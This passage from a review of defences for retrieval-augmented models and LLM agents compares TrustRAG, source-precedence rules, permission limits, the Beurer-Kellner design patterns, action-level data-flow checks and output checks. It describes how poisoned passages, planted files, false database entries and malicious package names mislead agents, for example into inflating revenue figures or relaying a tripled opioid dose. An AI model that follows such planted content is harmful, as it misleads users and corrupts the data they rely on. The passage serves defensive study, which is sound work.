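Results for these defences also change with the attack and the scoring. Dahal and Xiong tested an adapted version of TrustRAG, which removes suspicious passages and has the model resolve conflicts with its own knowledge. On HotpotQA with one poisoned passage, TrustRAG removed the attacker's answer from 20 replies and introduced it in 20 others, so the number of replies containing it stayed at 60 in 100. The researchers read those 40 pairs of replies and confirmed 16 of the removals but only six of the introductions. The other 14 replies counted as introductions mentioned the false claim but doubted or rejected it.

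TrustRAG cut endorsements of the attacker's answer from 35 to 11 in 100 replies, as counted by a judging model. An instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence raised the number to 61. The warning in the medical tests with invented terms had lowered the error rate, so warnings can help in one setting and do harm in another.

TrustRAG may make answers less useful. On 200 questions with a clean database, the judge confirmed 87 answers as correct without a defence but only 29 with TrustRAG. It couldn't decide on 147 of the TrustRAG answers, so Dahal and Xiong draw no conclusion about how much the defence reduces usefulness.

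Results also vary in other comparisons. TrustRAG was the most effective of the three defences in *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), while InstructRAG occasionally made attacks slightly more successful. *PRA-RAG* (2026), which also combines evidence from several passages, reports an attack success rate as low as 1% with little loss of accuracy on clean data. But in *DenialRAG* (2026), five attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded for 60% to 82% of HotpotQA questions even with TrustRAG in place, which suggests that a single defence of this kind is not enough. Defences tested only against fixed attacks can also look stronger than they are, because real attackers can adapt.

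### Deciding which source takes precedence

When sources disagree without a clear majority, the system needs a rule for choosing between them. Such a rule depends on provenance, a record of where an entry came from, who changed it and when. Wang and colleagues recommended both the rule and provenance records after their attacks on data agents.

In the revenue example, the company would keep its definitions in a register that only the finance department can edit, and would tell the agent that the register overrides column comments and uploaded files. If an attacker uploaded a file that says to multiply revenue by 1.5, the agent would keep the registered definition and report the conflict. This would work only if the system used its own access records to establish who issued each document, because an attacker can write "approved by finance" in a file.

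Giving one source precedence helps only if that source is sound. If ReliabilityRAG receives four documents about a dose and an attacker has altered two of them, the genuine and altered groups are equally large, so the program keeps the group that contains the highest-ranked document. It keeps the genuine pair if the altered documents rank third and fourth, but the altered pair if they rank first and fourth.

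Sampling documents by rank gave less protection when the highest-ranked document was altered. For larger collections, Shen and colleagues draw 20 samples of two documents each from the top 50 and compare the answers. Each document is 10% less likely to be drawn than the one ranked just above it. With these settings, the highest-ranked document should appear in about four of the 20 samples, while the lowest-ranked one should appear in any sample for only about 2% of questions. Using Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, the system answered 72% of a set of news questions correctly both without an attack and with the lowest-ranked document altered. Accuracy fell to 54% when the highest-ranked document was altered.

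In the revenue case, if an attacker alters the definition in the finance department's register, the precedence rule will make the agent reject every accurate copy elsewhere. A change log would still help the company find the alteration, restore the old text and trace the affected reports, provided the attacker couldn't edit the log. But someone would first have to suspect the register, and no rule that relies on the register can reveal an error in it.

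### Limiting what a misled system can do

Restricting an agent's permissions limits the damage when an attack succeeds. Suppose the data agent in the revenue example cannot send messages, runs its code in an isolated container, and has an account that can only read the sales table. An attacker couldn't use it to delete records or send them to a stranger, but the agent would still report the inflated total, because its job requires reading files and calculating. Supabase's read-only access has the same limitation.

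Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter principle in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. Once an agent has read untrusted text, the system should make it impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. The paper describes six ways to build such an agent, each of which makes it somewhat less useful.

| Pattern | What it forbids | What it costs |
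|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Showing the model the results of its actions | The agent can handle only requests its designers foresaw |
| Plan, then execute | Choosing new actions after reading outside data | The agent can't change course after an unexpected result |
| Map-reduce | Letting one document influence how the model processes another | The task must split into separate documents and restricted outputs |
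| Dual model | Letting a model that controls tools read untrusted text | The task must work without that model seeing the text |
| Code, then execute | Departing from a program written in advance | The program must anticipate everything the task needs |
| Context minimisation | Keeping text in the context after it has served its purpose | The answer can't take account of the details removed |

These patterns protect an assistant's choice of actions better than the content of those actions. If a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to a manager, a fixed plan stops a planted calendar entry from adding another recipient, but the entry can still change the email's text.

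Their case studies analyse possible designs and give no attack success rates. In the SQL case study, the agent can query databases and run Python code on the results. In the safer design, the model writes the query and the analysis code, and a program runs them without showing the model any rows, so text planted in the database can't reach the model. This would have stopped Pedro and colleagues' attack, in which a false job advert in the database made their chatbot report that there were no openings.

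Under this design, the SQL agent can still produce a single query and a chart, but it can't check whether the result answers the question and try another query. The design doesn't protect against a false column comment or business definition that the model reads before it writes the query. Running the Python code in isolation doesn't make the agent less useful, according to Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, but private data can still leak through the analysis or charts the agent returns.

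### Medical chatbots with trusted sources

Both medical case studies assume the source is sound and the user may be hostile. One chatbot answers questions from medicine leaflets, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues trust because drug companies are heavily regulated. Under context minimisation, the model only finds the relevant passages, which the user sees without commentary. This makes the chatbot less flexible but ensures it shows only text from the leaflet. A hostile prompt could still make the model leave out a warning, and if someone had altered the leaflet, the chatbot would reproduce the alteration exactly.

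The other chatbot passes a patient's symptoms to a medical database and, if the database has no suitable answer, to a doctor. It then explains the reply to the patient. To keep hostile text out of the explanation, the system deletes the patient's original message and, in a stricter version, the model's summary of the symptoms too. The explanation then can't address anything the patient said.

A further safeguard replaces the free-text summary with a form that has fixed options. Such a form would probably have kept the tripled opioid dose out of Doctronic's note to the doctor, if it had no field for a treatment suggested by the patient. The form leaves no room for instructions, but it would still accept a false answer, such as "allergic to penicillin" changed to "no known allergies".

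### Keeping documentation away from the coding agent

A software engineering agent reads online documentation, installs packages and changes code. Asking the developer to approve every risky step would remove much of the benefit of automation and can still miss indirect attacks. For example, the agent might add a line that imports a malicious package, which the developer then installs to make the program run.

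In the safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider, a separate model without tools reads the documentation and turns it into a strictly formatted list of available functions, with names limited to, for example, 30 characters. The coding agent receives only this list, so it loses the explanations and example code, which are often the reason for consulting documentation.

Removing the examples would also remove the insecure patterns that the models copied in the CodePoisonRAG experiments. It might be less effective against ImportSnare, because a malicious package name can fit within 30 characters. A list of approved packages would be needed to block such packages.

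### Checking each action as the agent works

A fixed plan can't deal with events that arise partway through a task. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) extends data flow control from single queries to whole agents. The system records the user's request, the agent's actions and the results in tables. Before the agent acts or replies, a program checks where the contents of that action or reply came from.

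In one case, a user asks for Joyce's health records, but the agent can't find them and returns Jake's. A rule allows a social security number in the reply only if it belongs to the patient named in the request, so the program blocks the reply, explains why and points the agent to permitted records. A similar rule might catch the patient swaps in the attacks on EHRAgent, but it would not catch a false dose stored in the right patient's record.

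Across four sets of test tasks, attack success rates fell from 30–74% to 0.2–14%. The agents also completed up to 12.7% more tasks, probably because the explanations helped them recover after a blocked action. The conditions favoured the defence because the researchers derived the rules from the tests' own safety requirements, and a model wrote most of them for individual tasks. A company would have to write its rules before knowing what an attacker might try. The system's design also assumes that users and rule writers are trustworthy.

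### Checking what comes out

Checking the output is the last chance to stop an error. A code scanner can find a missing path check whether or not anyone poisoned the examples, because it applies its own rules to the finished program. The knowledge-graph check on medical answers also tests the output independently, but it flagged many harmless answers too.

Asking the model to cite its sources gives less protection. In the leaflet case, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that citations make the model's choices visible but do not guarantee a correct answer. If someone has altered the leaflet, the citation will support the wrong answer.

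People and models can also become overloaded when they act as checkers. Approval requests for the SQL agent increase with the number of questions, retries and database accesses. Summers and Wu asked language models to check 13 queries against up to 32 simple rules, and found them less reliable and far slower than the database. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the models because they saw only the first 100 rows of each result, while many rules concerned averages over the data.

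A useful check on business figures needs numbers the attacker hasn't altered. Comparing reported revenue with bank receipts would probably expose a total inflated by half, but it could easily miss one that wrongly includes a few refunded orders, since payments and sales seldom match exactly within a quarter.
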